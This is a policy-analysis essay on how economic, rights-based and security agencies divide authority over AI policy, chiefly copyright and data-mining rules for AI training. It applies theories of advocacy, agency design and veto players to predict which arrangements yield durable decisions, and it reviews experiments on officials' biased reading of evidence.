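# Economic and rights-based agencies in government AI policy, and which arrangements produce lasting decisions

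## The bodies involved, the decisions they contest and what makes a decision durable

Companies train artificial intelligence (AI) models on billions of texts, images and recordings, many of them under copyright, and governments disagree about whether the companies need the copyright owners' permission. In August 2025 Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on the economy, asked whether the law should stop requiring permission. That October the Attorney-General, the minister responsible for copyright, said it should not.

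Most governments have arguments like this one over AI policy. A single AI system can raise a company's output, copy a novelist's work, expose a patient's records and help a stranger break into a power grid, and in most countries a different ministry or regulator handles each of those effects. These bodies work from different instructions, so they often reach different answers to the same question. Countries vary widely in which body makes the final decision and how long that decision lasts.

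### Economic, rights and security bodies

An economic body is a ministry, commission or regulator that its government judges mainly by output, productivity, investment or competition. Australia's Productivity Commission is a clear example because section 8 of the *Productivity Commission Act 1998* requires it to have regard to the need to raise living standards through higher productivity, and to the need to reduce regulation of industry where that is consistent with the government's social and economic goals. A body with those instructions could hardly study the data economy without asking what copyright costs. The Commission asked this in its interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), but made no recommendation on copyright, as the Copyright Agency (2025) pointed out in *PC Interim Report on Harnessing Data and Digital Technology*.

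Competition regulators are economic bodies too. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has a statutory duty to promote competition for the benefit of consumers, which does not commit it to supporting AI developers or any other party. A former chair of its Australian counterpart urged his government in November 2026 to rethink proposed copyright changes and called for licensing negotiations or court intervention, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026). Ministries are harder to classify. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) counts as an economic body because ministers want it to deliver investment and growth, but like most British ministries it has no founding statute that sets out its purpose.

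A rights body is a ministry or authority whose main duty is to protect legal rights, such as a justice or culture ministry, a data protection authority or a human rights commission. The Australian Human Rights Commission describes its legal duty as working for the greatest possible benefit of Australians, with regard to the principle that every person is born free and equal in dignity and rights. It inquires into complaints of unlawful discrimination and tries to conciliate them under section 11 of the *Australian Human Rights Commission Act 1986*.

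The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces privacy law, has a more mixed brief. Its core duty is to secure an appropriate level of protection for personal data. Parliament revised the brief in 2025. According to a UK Government factsheet, the core duty is now part of a "principal objective" that also includes promoting public trust. Beneath that objective are further duties, including one to consider the desirability of promoting innovation. The ICO takes this last duty seriously enough to publish a progress report, *Objective 2*, on innovation and economic growth. The report covers the impact assessments the ICO carries out before it acts, to check that it does not burden companies unduly. The ICO is still a rights body, since protection comes first in the statute, but it can't be expected to behave like a pure one.

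Security bodies are responsible for national security or public safety. Britain's domestic intelligence service, MI5, is charged by statute with protecting national security. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, may act only for national security, for the country's economic well-being against foreign threats, or against serious crime. These agencies don't fit on a scale from economic to rights-based, because a security body may want to hold back a dangerous model, which reduces economic output, and may also want access to data that a privacy authority would refuse. The UK's AI Security Institute is hard to classify because it does security work, testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks, but sits inside DSIT.

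### Rights that pull in different directions

Rights bodies can disagree with one another because "rights" covers different kinds of rights. Copyright is a property right. Its owner can license it, sell it or leave it to heirs, and is often a company rather than the author. Privacy and freedom from discrimination belong to a person, who cannot sell them in the same way.

Privacy law, which European countries call data protection law, covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. An organisation in the UK or the EU needs a legal ground to collect or use such data. The possible grounds include consent and a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not override. The person can ask to see the data, have mistakes corrected and, in many cases, object to the use. Copyright protects the way an author has expressed an idea, but anyone can repeat the underlying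 facts.

When a newspaper interviews a named cancer patient, the newspaper or the journalist owns the copyright in the words. Copyright does not cover the fact of her illness, but that fact is her personal data. An AI developer that buys a licence from the newspaper has dealt with the copyright but still has to answer to the privacy regulator.

Sometimes the rights conflict directly. To find out whether a hiring program rejects more Black applicants than white ones, someone has to record the applicants' race, which is among the data that privacy law protects most strictly. A human rights commission has good reason to want that record, while a data protection authority has good reason to ask whether the employer needs it, who will see it and when it will be deleted.

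### Three contested areas

Frontier AI safety concerns the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Officials argue over whether developers must test these models for dangerous abilities before release, whether they must report accidents, and who may stop a release. Security bodies often claim this area, and so do economic bodies, since industry ministers court the same developers as investors. Rights bodies tend to have less of a role, perhaps because no one can file a complaint about a catastrophe that has not happened.

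High-risk AI is AI used where mistakes can seriously harm people, such as in hiring, credit, policing or health care. In these settings there is someone who can complain, such as a person who did not get a job or a loan. When software screens scans for breast cancer, an economic body will think first of shorter queues and of an industry that could sell the software abroad. A rights body will ask whether the software misses more tumours in some groups of women than in others, and how a patient could find out. Both can be right, and they usually disagree over who must do the checking and who pays for it.

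The third area is the copyright and privacy rules on what data developers may feed into their models. These rules have produced the most open conflict between ministries so far.

### Text and data mining exceptions and opt-outs

Copyright doesn't protect facts, but training a model on an article can still infringe it because training involves copying the article. Copying a protected work requires the owner's permission unless the law makes an exception. A developer downloads the works, removes duplicates and harmful material, splits the text into short units, converts these into numbers, and uses them to train the model to predict the next word. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes these stages in detail. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), written to advise the EU's Court of Justice, also treats training as involving acts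 of reproduction, though Szpunar considered the training questions in that case hypothetical and therefore inadmissible.

A text and data mining exception lets people copy protected works for computer analysis without asking. A medical researcher might use one to scan thousands of papers for signs that a drug has an unnoticed side effect. Countries draw the line in very different places:

- In the UK, the exception covers non-commercial research only, as the Intellectual Property Office's *Exceptions to copyright* (2014) explains, so a company training a model for sale in the UK cannot rely on it.
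- The EU has one exception for scientific research and a general one, open to companies, from which owners can opt out.
- In Japan, the copying is lawful if nobody means to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments in the work and the use does not unreasonably harm the owner.
- Singapore makes no distinction between commercial and non-commercial use, provided the user had lawful access.
- The United States has no specific exception. Developers there rely on "fair use", a defence that courts weigh case by case, and rights holders and developers have reportedly brought more than 70 copyright cases involving AI.

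International treaties limit the copyright exceptions a government can adopt. An exception must apply only in special cases, and must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably prejudice the owner.

Under an opt-out scheme, developers may train on a work unless its owner objects. Ordinary copyright requires the developer to find the owner and ask permission, whereas an opt-out requires the owner to find a way to object, which for works online in the EU must be in a form that software can read. A publisher with its own website and technical staff can manage this, but it is much harder for a photographer whose pictures appear on dozens of sites she does not control.

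When the UK government consulted on such a scheme, creative industries called the opt-out impractical, while some AI companies and researchers complained that the scheme would still be stricter than the rules in other countries. Copying is governed by the copyright law of the place where it happens, so a developer can train abroad, and economic bodies fear that strict rules will drive investment away. The government, however, concluded that it was uncertain whether reform would secure significant AI development in the UK.

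### Five ways of dividing authority

Whether copyright counts as an economic matter or a rights matter depends partly on which agency handles it. In Australia, the Attorney-General is responsible for copyright. In Japan, the Agency for Cultural Affairs issues the guidance. In India, the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade published the working paper on AI training in December 2025, proposing that developers could use any lawfully accessed work but would have to pay.

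In each of these cases, a lead ministry is responsible for the decision and only consults the others. This arrangement is quick and makes clear whom to blame, but it gives one side's view of the question an early advantage. For example, Attorney-General Rowland framed the choice in *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges emerging from AI* (2025) as one about creators, whose work developers would otherwise take "for free and without permission".

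With a joint lead, two ministries share responsibility and neither can decide without the other. The UK's copyright work comes close. The UK Government published its 2026 report under the names of both DSIT and the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, though this does not prove that each had a veto. Parliament gave ministers nine months from 19 June 2025 to produce the report (Wilkins, 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*). They published it on 18 March 2026, the last day allowed, and put off any reform of the law. The joint lead may not be why they put off reform, because the public consultation was also badly split and one ministry on its own might have hesitated too.

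A centre-of-government office is a unit in the head of government's own department that coordinates the ministries. Australia's prime minister and two of his ministers announced one in July 2026, effective the same day (Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, *AI in Australia's interests*, 2026). Its brief is to "unlock AI training in Australia" with strong copyright protections for creators (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Office of AI*), so one office is now responsible for both sides of the old dispute. An office like this can force a settlement that two ministries would never reach by themselves, but only while the prime minister cares about it, and the next prime minister can close it just as quickly.

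An independent regulator, such as the ICO, decides individual cases under a general law, and ministers cannot tell it what to decide. They can, however, ask Parliament to redesign it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* revises the regulator's duties, abolishes the office of Information Commissioner, which is held by one person, and transfers its functions to a new corporate body, the Information Commission.

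Finally, a statute can give rights authorities powers that they keep no matter which ministry leads on AI. In its human rights work, the Australian Human Rights Commission can obtain documents and examine witnesses under sections 21 and 22 of its 1986 Act. A minister cannot withdraw these powers unless Parliament amends the Act. However, they are much weaker than the power to prohibit a practice.

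Governments combine these arrangements. The UK has a joint lead on copyright and an independent regulator for privacy, and a developer training on newspaper archives has to deal with both.

### What counts as durable

A decision is durable if its substance is still in force, officials or courts have put it into practice, and it has survived at least one change of responsible minister or government. The last two conditions matter because a law can stay on the books for decades without being applied, and a decision can look secure while the minister who made it is still in office. The UK's exception for non-commercial research meets all three conditions. It has been law since 2014, researchers have official guidance on using it, and the Labour government that took office in 2024 left it in place.

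A decision can be kept, amended, postponed or reversed. It is kept if its substance stands, and amended if its terms change but its core survives. For example, Parliament kept the ICO's duty to protect personal data but added new duties alongside it. A decision is postponed if the text stands but the government moves the start date back, and reversed if the government repeals it, revokes it or replaces it with its opposite. Distinguishing amendment from reversal takes judgement. If a country requires consent for AI training and later allows training unless the owner objects, that is a reversal, even if the government makes the change by amending the same section. Postponement can also be ambiguous, since a government that repeatedly delays a rule may be reversing it without saying so.

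Proposals, pauses and enacted rules need to be counted separately. In December 2024 the UK government set out four options for copyright and AI and preferred an exception with an opt-out. The consultation drew 11,520 submissions, most respondents rejected that option, and in March 2026 the government dropped its preference. Counting this as a reversal would make British copyright policy look unstable, but the government had only abandoned a proposal, and the 1988 copyright statute applied as before.

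The government then paused, saying it would not reform the law until it was confident that reform would meet its aims. In August 2026 it answered Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*, a petition for compulsory disclosure of training data, by pointing to a review it had announced in March. A pause has no text to repeal and nothing for officials to enforce, so it cannot fail the tests for durability in the way a rule can. Counting it as a success would overrate governments that put off decisions. Meanwhile, the existing law stays in force, and whoever it favours gains for as long as the delay lasts.

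How hard a decision is to undo also depends on whether the government makes it through a statute, a regulation, an executive order, guidance or a ministerial statement. A minister's promise to leave the law alone is among the easiest to undo, because no parliament has to vote to break it. Australia's refusal of October 2025 took that form, and within a year its government was privately consulting on allowing AI training by default with an opt-out, as Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) reported.

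Most AI decisions are less than three years old, and few have been through a change of government. For the rest, "kept" means only that the decision has been kept so far.

A lasting decision is not necessarily a good one. Since 1988, UK law has given copyright to works that a computer generates without a human author. The rule survived nine changes of prime minister before the government proposed removing it in March 2026, having found no evidence of its continuing value. Perhaps it lasted because so few people relied on it that nobody bothered to object. Conversely, a frontier AI safety rule that lawmakers designed for the models of 2024 may need rewriting by 2027, and a government that rewrites it promptly could be doing its job well.

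## What theory predicts about mandates, evidence and durability

If economic and rights bodies keep giving different answers, a government could merge them or tell every ministry to weigh the public interest as a whole. Few governments do either. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, noted that a labour ministry exists to defend wage earners and an industry ministry to promote industry, while no ministry has the job of weighing all these interests together. He and Mathias Dewatripont explained this by arguing that one-sided ministries find evidence that an even-handed one would not look for. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) sets out the full argument, which resembles the case for having a prosecutor and a defence lawyer instead of one impartial investigator.

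### One investigator or two advocates

Dewatripont and Tirole start by assuming that rewards depend only on what the head of government decides. She can't easily promise to reward evidence, because it is hard to describe before anyone has found it, but everybody can see her decision. Lawyers often earn more when their client wins, even if their arguments were clumsy, and a minister's reputation depends a good deal on whether the department got the decision it wanted.

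Suppose a rule requires AI developers to get permission to train on copyrighted work. The prime minister can loosen the rule, tighten it or leave it alone. There might be evidence that the rule drives investment away, and there might be evidence that creators are losing income in spite of it. Each exists with probability 1/2, independently of the other. A study can look for one of them, costs 1 and always finds the evidence if it exists. If only the first turns up, the prime minister loosens the rule, and if only the second turns up, she tightens it. If neither turns up, or if both do and cancel out, she leaves the rule alone.

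Suppose she hires one investigator, who must commission any studies at the outset, and pays him a bonus whenever the rule changes. With one study, he earns the bonus with probability 1/2. With both, exactly one piece of evidence exists in two of the four equally likely cases, so the probability is still 1/2. The second study costs 1 and gains him nothing. A bigger bonus doesn't help, because it raises the payoff from one study just as much. A bonus for leaving the rule alone doesn't help either, because he could earn it without doing any work. An investigator who could wait for the first result would do a little better, since he would commission the second study if the first found nothing, but he would never look for evidence that might cancel what he had found.

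If research stops after one study that looked only for lost investment, the prime minister wrongly loosens the rule when both pieces of evidence exist, and misses the case for tightening it when only the other piece exists. Each situation arises one time in four, so she makes the wrong decision half the time.

Now the prime minister gives each study to a different body, and pays each body 4 if the decision goes its way and nothing otherwise. The economic body wins only if its evidence exists and the rights body's does not, which has probability 1/4. Without searching it would never win, and if it searches its expected reward is 1, exactly the cost of the study, so it is just willing to search. The same goes for the rights body. Both search, the prime minister sees any evidence that exists, and on average she pays 2, the cost of the two studies. In general, as Tirole shows, if a study costs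 K and succeeds with probability x, each advocate needs a reward of K/(x(1−x)) for winning.

None of this would matter if she could pay for the evidence itself, because she could then give one investigator 2 for each piece he found, and he would look for both. Tirole concedes that real rewards depend partly on the evidence and partly on the decision, since people close to a decision remember who made a good case as well as who won. He and Dewatripont also assume that the decision-maker weighs the evidence correctly, which experiments on officials can test.

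### Rarer evidence and hidden evidence

When evidence is rare, a second find seldom cancels the first, so a single investigator will look for both pieces if the bonus is large enough. Under Tirole's conditions, the bonus must be at least K/(x(1−2x)), where K is the cost of a study and x is the chance that it finds evidence. This minimum grows without limit as x approaches 1/2. The table holds K at 1 and assumes that earnings cannot be negative.

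| Probability that each piece exists | Bonus one investigator needs | Average bill, one investigator | Reward each advocate needs | Average bill, two advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 12.5 | 2.25 | 11.1 | 2 |
| 1 in 4 | 8 | 3 | 5.3 | 2 |
| 2 in 5 | 12.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 2 |
| 1 in 2 | no bonus is enough | – | 4 | 2 |

A single investigator therefore costs an eighth more than two advocates when evidence is unlikely to be found, and three times as much when the chance of finding it is nearly one half. By this reasoning, the three contested areas of AI policy may need different arrangements. Decisive evidence on whether a model could cause a catastrophe is probably scarce on both sides, so one institute might do the work nearly as well as two rivals. Studies of copyright are more likely to find evidence for either side, which gives a single neutral body more reason to stop investigating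 early.

The result changes again if the investigator can hide evidence. With even odds and a bonus of 4, a single investigator will then commission both studies, because he can publish whichever one produces a change and hide the other. The prime minister makes the wrong decision only when both pieces of evidence exist, which happens one time in four. She gets better decisions from this investigator than from one who can't hide evidence, but she pays 3 on average for work that costs 2.

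Advocates have a reason to hide evidence only when they find something that helps the other side, as an environment ministry might if it discovered that a pollutant is very expensive to remove. Suppose the economic body looks for lost investment, finds that photographers have lost most of their income, and keeps quiet. If the rights body has found nothing, the prime minister leaves the rule alone, although someone in her own government holds good evidence for tightening it. Tirole calls this "immobility". It is a real drawback of the advocates system, and an impartial body would be less prone to it.

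In *Sequential Advocacy*, Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) cite a result by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. A decision-maker who understands what each side wants can draw conclusions when a side stays silent, but one who doesn't is better off with several rival parties, because one of them will usually speak up. A minister new to a subject therefore gains most from hearing rivals.

Beniers and colleagues' own contribution concerns timing. If both bodies search over the same months and the economic body finds something early, the rights body can no longer win. It can only restore the status quo, and it will give up unless it is rewarded for that. But a body can sometimes collect a reward for the status quo without working, so the government overpays. The government can avoid this by letting one body go first and basing the second body's reward on what the first found. In the example,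 the first body would still earn 4 for winning. The second would earn 2, either for blocking the change if the first had found something or for getting its own change if the first had found nothing.

Many European governments draw up their budgets this way. Spending ministries bid for money, the finance ministry argues for cuts, and the prime minister or cabinet decides. The process makes either the decision slower or the search for evidence less thorough. Australia's 2025 copyright debate followed roughly this order, except that the Productivity Commission had made no recommendation for the Attorney-General to reject.

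Opponents may also have very unequal means. *The War of Information* (Pesendorfer, 2006) models two advocates who supply costly information to a voter for as long as either will pay for it. The advocate with lower costs is more likely to win, and the voter benefits if that advocate's costs rise. By the same logic, a court would set the burden of proof in favour of the side that finds evidence more expensive. An industry ministry can ask a handful of large AI developers for figures, but measuring illustrators' losses means finding thousands of illustrators. Treating the two sides alike would then favour the ministry.

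### Why ministries settle on one goal

Officials in real ministries become one-sided even without bonuses for winning. They work partly for promotion and their next job, and other people judge them on what is visible. If everyone judges an industry ministry's staff by the investment they attract, effort on anything else doesn't show how able they are, so they have reason to neglect it. Outsiders then have reason to ignore it too. Tirole shows that this pattern can settle on either of two tasks, and that an even split is fragile because a slight private preference for one task is enough to tip it. A clear instruction in a statute can determine which task officials favour. Staff who believe in the mission also cost less, since *Partisan Advocates*, a paper in the Bulletin of Economic Research, finds that decision-makers can hire partisan agents for less than impartial ones, especially when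 each argues one side.

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, looked at US agencies with several legal duties, such as the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new drugs quickly and ensure they are safe. He predicts that an agency will overdo whatever is easy to measure and neglect any duty that is hard to measure and gets in the way. This can happen simply because Congress can see one kind of success better than the other, even if industry hasn't captured the agency and its staff agree with Congress. His main case is the US Forest Service, which must look after timber, wildlife and recreation, and which some observers accuse of putting timber first. The UK's DSIT has a similar problem with AI, because it can add up the investment it has attracted but nobody can count the accidents that its AI Security Institute has prevented.

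One response is to move the neglected duty to another agency. Ting (2002), in *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies*, works out when a legislature should do that. In his model, a legislature can assign two tasks to one agency or split them between two. It sees whether each task succeeds but not how hard an agency works. It sets a budget in advance and can offer a reward afterwards, such as a friendlier committee hearing or more money next year. Success on either task is worth 1 to the legislature and may be worth more or less to each agency.

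If the agencies value both tasks at less than 1, the legislature should merge them. It can then offer an extra reward for succeeding at both tasks, which pushes a reluctant agency to work harder on each. Without rewards, merging is never better than splitting. If the agencies value even one task at 1 or more, the legislature should split them. An agency that is keen on its task needs no reward, only a budget equal to what the legislature wants spent. If merged, it would divert money and effort from the other task.

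Ting applies this to the American armed forces, where each of the four services flies its own aircraft, an arrangement reformers call wasteful. The Air Force prefers to bomb targets well behind the front line and would probably neglect the job of supporting ground troops if it were given it. The Army and the Marines want that support for their own soldiers, so it makes sense to leave the task with them.

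On this reasoning, a ministry that wants AI investment at least as much as parliament does should not also run safety testing, and Britain's arrangement looks like a mistake. That conclusion calls for caution, because Ting isolates the strategic effect by assuming that merging agencies brings no efficiency gains. But an institute inside an industry ministry may learn things from the ministry's contacts with developers that an outsider would not. Ting also assumes that the agencies answer to a single political master. After a split, someone still has to reconcile the two agencies, and Biber warns that whoever does may be as skewed as the old agency was.

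A gentler remedy is to leave the decision with the same agency and give another agency the right to comment. J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman's *Public Agencies as Lobbyists* (2005), as Biber summarises it, tested this on the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses hydroelectric dams in the United States. For years the Commission had put quick approval ahead of its duty to consider the environment. In 1986 Congress passed a law requiring it to take the comments of fish and wildlife agencies more seriously. Afterwards the Commission attached more environmental conditions to its licences, and the increase correlated with greater participation by the wildlife agencies. This is only a correlation, and the analysis left out the possible effect of lawsuits, but it is unusually good evidence that consultation can change decisions.

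This matters for the lead ministry, which must consult other ministries but can then ignore them. Comments made a difference for the dams because a statute required that they be taken seriously. Biber doubts that comments alone would work as well when the stakes rise, and he cites evidence that agencies go easy on one another when criticism could hurt them politically. The lead ministry may also not want to share the issue. In Herrera and Ting's *Turf Wars*, an agency that owns an issue decides whether to share it, knowing that a partner would improve the work but also compete for the credit. A stronger arrangement than consultation lets the second agency block the first, as US wildlife officials can in effect do when a federal project threatens an endangered species. That protects the neglected goal much better but leads to litigation and delay. Congress gives several agencies overlapping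 powers so often that Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, call the resulting coordination problem inevitable.

### Why decisions survive their makers

A new government can reverse its predecessor's policies even when strong evidence supports them. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argues that policy is more stable when there are more veto players and when their views are further apart. A veto player is a person or group whose agreement a government needs to change a policy.

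A scale from 0 to 10 shows why. At 0, AI developers may train on anything, and at 10 they need permission for every work. An economic ministry wants 2, a rights ministry wants 8, and each prefers whatever is closer to its own position. If the law is at 5, any loosening is worse for the rights ministry and any tightening is worse for the economic ministry, so they can't agree on a change. The same is true anywhere between 2 and 8. If the law is at 10, both ministries would gain from a move to anything between 6 and 10, and the outcome depends on who writes the draft. The economic ministry would propose something just above 6, and the rights ministry would propose 8.

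Without a joint lead, an economic lead ministry would move the law from 5 to 2, and a rights ministry that took over after an election would move it to 8. Companies would face two changes in the law instead of none. But a joint lead would keep the law at 5 even if 5 were a bad policy.

A third ministry that wanted 5 could block only changes that the first two already block, so the number of ministries is a poor guide to stability. Changes of government matter more. If an election brings in ministers who want 1 and 3, both will agree to move away from 5, so the old deadlock will no longer keep the policy there.

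It is also unclear whether ministries are veto players at all. Tsebelis's veto players get their power from a constitution, as a second chamber does, or from a coalition that needs their votes. In a single-party government, a prime minister can quickly end a dispute between two departments by giving the whole matter to one of them. A joint lead should be much more durable when two coalition parties each hold one of the ministries.

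Legislators can deliberately make a policy harder to change. Terry Moe's *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) begins with politicians who know that their opponents will one day hold office. As Ting summarises it, a winning coalition may protect a task from future attacks by placing it in a friendly department or an independent commission. It can also write detailed duties into the statute so that later ministers have less room to reinterpret them. Moe argued that these devices also restrict officials who need to adapt, and that opponents with enough votes to demand concessions will use the same devices to build an agency that cannot work well. These drawbacks could be serious for frontier AI, where even a good rule can need rewriting within a few years.

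Tirole adds a reason to doubt whether governments should bind their successors. A supplier to the state can lower its future costs by investing now. It will invest under a long contract, which lets it keep the savings, but not under a short one, because it expects the next government to cut the price as soon as its costs fall. Long contracts therefore look better unless the first government is too close to the supplier, in which case a long contract locks in an overpriced deal that the next government could otherwise have ended. Governments face much the same choice when AI companies ask for a copyright exception that is guaranteed to last for a set period. The guarantee would encourage the companies to build, but it would protect the exception equally well if lobbying had produced it.

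Investment can also protect a policy without any guarantee. Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows American reforms after Congress passed them. In 1978 Congress began to end federal control of air fares and routes. Airlines rebuilt their networks around hubs, new carriers entered the market, and the agency that had set the fares closed. By then, restoring the old system would have meant dismantling a new industry. The Tax Reform Act of 1986, which traded lower rates for fewer tax breaks, was less durable. Congress raised the top rate twice within seven years and added new breaks. The groups that had lost their breaks still had lobbyists, while the taxpayers who gained had made no investments that depended on the reform.

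In AI policy, companies' investments could entrench almost any rule. A copyright rule that requires AI developers to get permission becomes harder to repeal as publishers sell licences, and an exception to copyright becomes harder to repeal as developers build data centres that depend on it. Companies that have paid auditors to check their hiring software have a motive to defend the law that required the audits, because repeal would benefit competitors who waited. But companies invest only if they expect a rule to last, so a government that keeps hinting it may change its mind discourages the spending that would have made the rule harder to repeal.

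### Four predictions and what could be wrong with them

Governments with a joint lead should make fewer decisions than governments with a single lead ministry, and reverse a smaller share of them. A related theory of the US Congress, *Committee Jurisdiction, Congressional Behavior and Policy Outcomes*, implies that fights between committees over who handles a bill generally produce more moderate policy, and tests this on internet copyright bills. A successor should find moderate policy easier to accept.

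Prime ministers probably give two departments joint responsibility for questions on which they already disagree. Those questions would be slow to settle under any arrangement, as British copyright reform might have been. Comparing countries that faced the same question with different arrangements reduces this selection bias but doesn't remove it.

Statutes should outlast executive acts, because an executive can replace an order alone but needs the legislature's consent to repeal a statute. The White House's review of new regulations is an exception. It survived three changes of president, two of them between parties, although any president could have cancelled it. President Reagan ordered agencies in 1981 to submit the costs and benefits of their major rules to the Office of Management and Budget. President Clinton replaced the order in 1993 with one that covered fewer rules but kept the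 review, and George W. Bush kept Clinton's order with amendments.

Perhaps a decision's legal form matters less to its survival than whether the next leader finds it useful. Legislatures may also pass statutes mainly where agreement is already broad, in which case the agreement explains why the policy lasts. Statistics can show whether laws last longer than executive orders, but they will have trouble separating these causes.

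Where separate bodies argue each side, governments should get better evidence than where one body weighs everything. One sign of this would be an official report containing facts that a rival body's report left out. The strongest objection is in *Collusion and the Organization of Delegated Expertise* (Gromb and Martimort, 2007), which compares one expert gathering two pieces of information with two experts gathering one each. Two experts are better if no one colludes. But the cheapest way to keep them honest is to reward each expert only when the two reports agree and events confirm them. This gives the experts a reason to coordinate their reports in advance. It also gives the decision-maker a reason to bribe one expert to contradict the other, to avoid paying the other in full. Two experts can still be better if only one of these kinds of collusion is possible, but a single expert is better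 if both are.

Ministries in one cabinet are well placed to collude with each other and with the head of government, since their officials meet every week and their ministers owe their jobs to the same leader. Gromb and Martimort identify public reporting as the safeguard, so the prediction should hold best where bodies publish their evidence before ministers bargain over it.

A centre-of-government office will probably settle disputes between ministries quickly, but its settlements may be overturned whenever the leader changes. Some evidence may also be lost. In a model of how ministries control state-owned companies, Tirole remarks that a prime minister who routinely took over the ministries' tasks would undo the benefit of having separate ministries. The same could happen if one office starts weighing both sides of the copyright question itself.

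The White House review also counts against this prediction, because the office that runs it belongs to the president's own staff and has served presidents of both parties. The office lasted partly because Congress had created it by statute in 1980, before Reagan's order gave it the job of review, and because it holds a power that every president wants. Agencies that defied it also risked offending the people who approve their budgets. An office that a prime minister sets up to end one quarrel between ministries is much less useful to the next prime minister, who may have promised the losing side something different.

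## Surveys and experiments on how officials judge evidence

The economists who defend having rival ministries assume that whoever hears both sides interprets the evidence correctly. Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and accept information that fits one's existing beliefs, gives some reason to doubt this. Psychologists have documented it in the general public for decades. Experiments on officials and politicians show how much it affects people who handle evidence as part of their job, and surveys show whether their views vary by department.

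### The same figures about skin cream and the minimum wage

In *Biased Policy Professionals* (2019), Banuri, Dercon and Gauri tested staff of the World Bank and of Britain's Department for International Development (DfID), which then ran the country's foreign aid. Both employers require their staff to be impartial. The researchers invited random samples of staff from headquarters and country offices, and 2,053 people replied at the World Bank (43% of those invited) and 825 at DfID (72%).

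Each respondent saw a table of four numbers and chose which of two statements fitted it. For one in five, the table reported a trial of a skin cream. For the others, it covered localities in an unnamed country, some of which had raised their minimum wage, and counted those where the incomes of the poorest 40% had risen or fallen four years later. The numbers were identical in both cases. One version of the minimum wage table looked like this:

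| | Incomes of the poorest rose | Incomes of the poorest fell |
|---|---|---|
| Localities that raised the minimum wage | 223 | 75 |
| Localities that did not | 107 | 21 |

The table fits the claim that the poorest lose from a higher wage, because incomes rose in 75% of the localities that raised the wage and in 84% of those that did not. At a glance the higher wage seems to have helped, because incomes rose in 223 localities that raised it and in 107 that did not. In the other version, the researchers swapped the column headings, which reverses the right answer.

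Among respondents who saw the skin cream figures, 65% answered correctly, compared with 45% of those who saw the minimum wage figures, which is worse than guessing. Later in the survey, respondents placed themselves on a scale from 1 (incomes should be more equal) to 10 (people need larger differences as an incentive). When the figures showed that a higher minimum wage hurt the poor, people at the egalitarian end were 6.3 percentage points less likely to read them correctly than people in the middle. When the figures showed that it helped, people at the opposite end were 7.2 points less likely to read them correctly than people in the middle.

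These effects of opinion are much smaller than the 20-point gap between the two topics. People in the middle of the scale also did badly on the minimum wage, so most of the gap must have another cause, perhaps the longer and more complicated story that came with the table. Opinion had no detectable effect on the skin cream answers, but only about 240 people saw each version, too few to rule out an effect of the same size.

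World Bank and DfID staff were about equally accurate, and their opinions affected their answers in much the same way, though World Bank staff favoured income differences slightly more (4.91 on the scale, against 4.21 at DfID). Both organisations exist to reduce poverty, so their similarity is weak evidence of how an industry ministry and a privacy regulator would compare. Respondents with economics degrees were about 7 percentage points more likely to be right, whichever topic they saw. Economic bodies probably employ more economists than rights bodies do, which could make their staff better at reading tables without making them any fairer.

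The researchers also asked about a disease expected to infect 12,000 people. One treatment would certainly save 4,000 of them, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save no one. Only 22% chose the gamble, but 65% chose it when the researchers described the same options by the number of people who would die. Ministries can easily influence each other's judgments about AI in the same way. Using the same trial, an economic body can count the tumours that screening software would find, while a rights body counts the ones it would miss.

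### From one official's mistake to an agency's position

Anonymous tests measure the judgment of individual officials, which can differ from their agency's position. Dercon (2016), in *From Biased Bureaucrats to Mindful Mandarins*, a presentation he gave as DfID's chief economist, warned that the results "don't mean that organizations are biased". Colleagues, lawyers and a minister usually review a ministry's draft before publication, and they can correct mistakes or introduce them. A ministry can also publish a one-sided submission even if every author read the figures correctly, because its statute determines which figures they look for.

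In a small test of whether colleagues correct each other, Banuri et al. had 81 DfID economists at a retreat answer the questions alone in the morning and then again in pairs, after a short discussion. Accuracy on the tables rose by 12%, though some of the gain may come from seeing the same question twice. Discussion did not reduce the effect of wording on the disease question. The researchers suspect that discussion helps when there is a right answer that people recognise once somebody points it out, but not when the question is how much risk to accept.

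Much of the argument over AI is about how much risk to accept, so a joint lead may not bring two ministries closer on that question. The pairs also came from the same department and profession. Pairing an economic official with a rights official would be a better test of what a joint lead does, but no one has done this.

### Whether the department predicts an official's views

Hooghe (2012), in *The European Commission in the 21st Century*, analysed an autumn 2008 survey of officials at the European Commission, the EU's executive. Of the 4,621 officials sampled, 1,901 replied. They placed themselves on a scale from 0 (a greater role for government in the economy) to 10 (a greater role for markets). The average was 6.02 in departments that extend markets, such as trade and competition, and 5.02 in departments that correct them, such as environment, social policy and regional policy.

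The one-point difference is real but modest, at about half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread). If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen official from the first group would be more pro-market than one from the second about 64 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. The gap between officials from countries that joined the EU from 2004 onwards and their colleagues was slightly larger (6.27 against 5.19). The two groups of departments did not differ reliably on social questions such as abortion and same-sex marriage. Few of the market-correcting departments are rights bodies, so the survey is only an indirect guide to how staff in a justice ministry would compare with those in an industry ministry.

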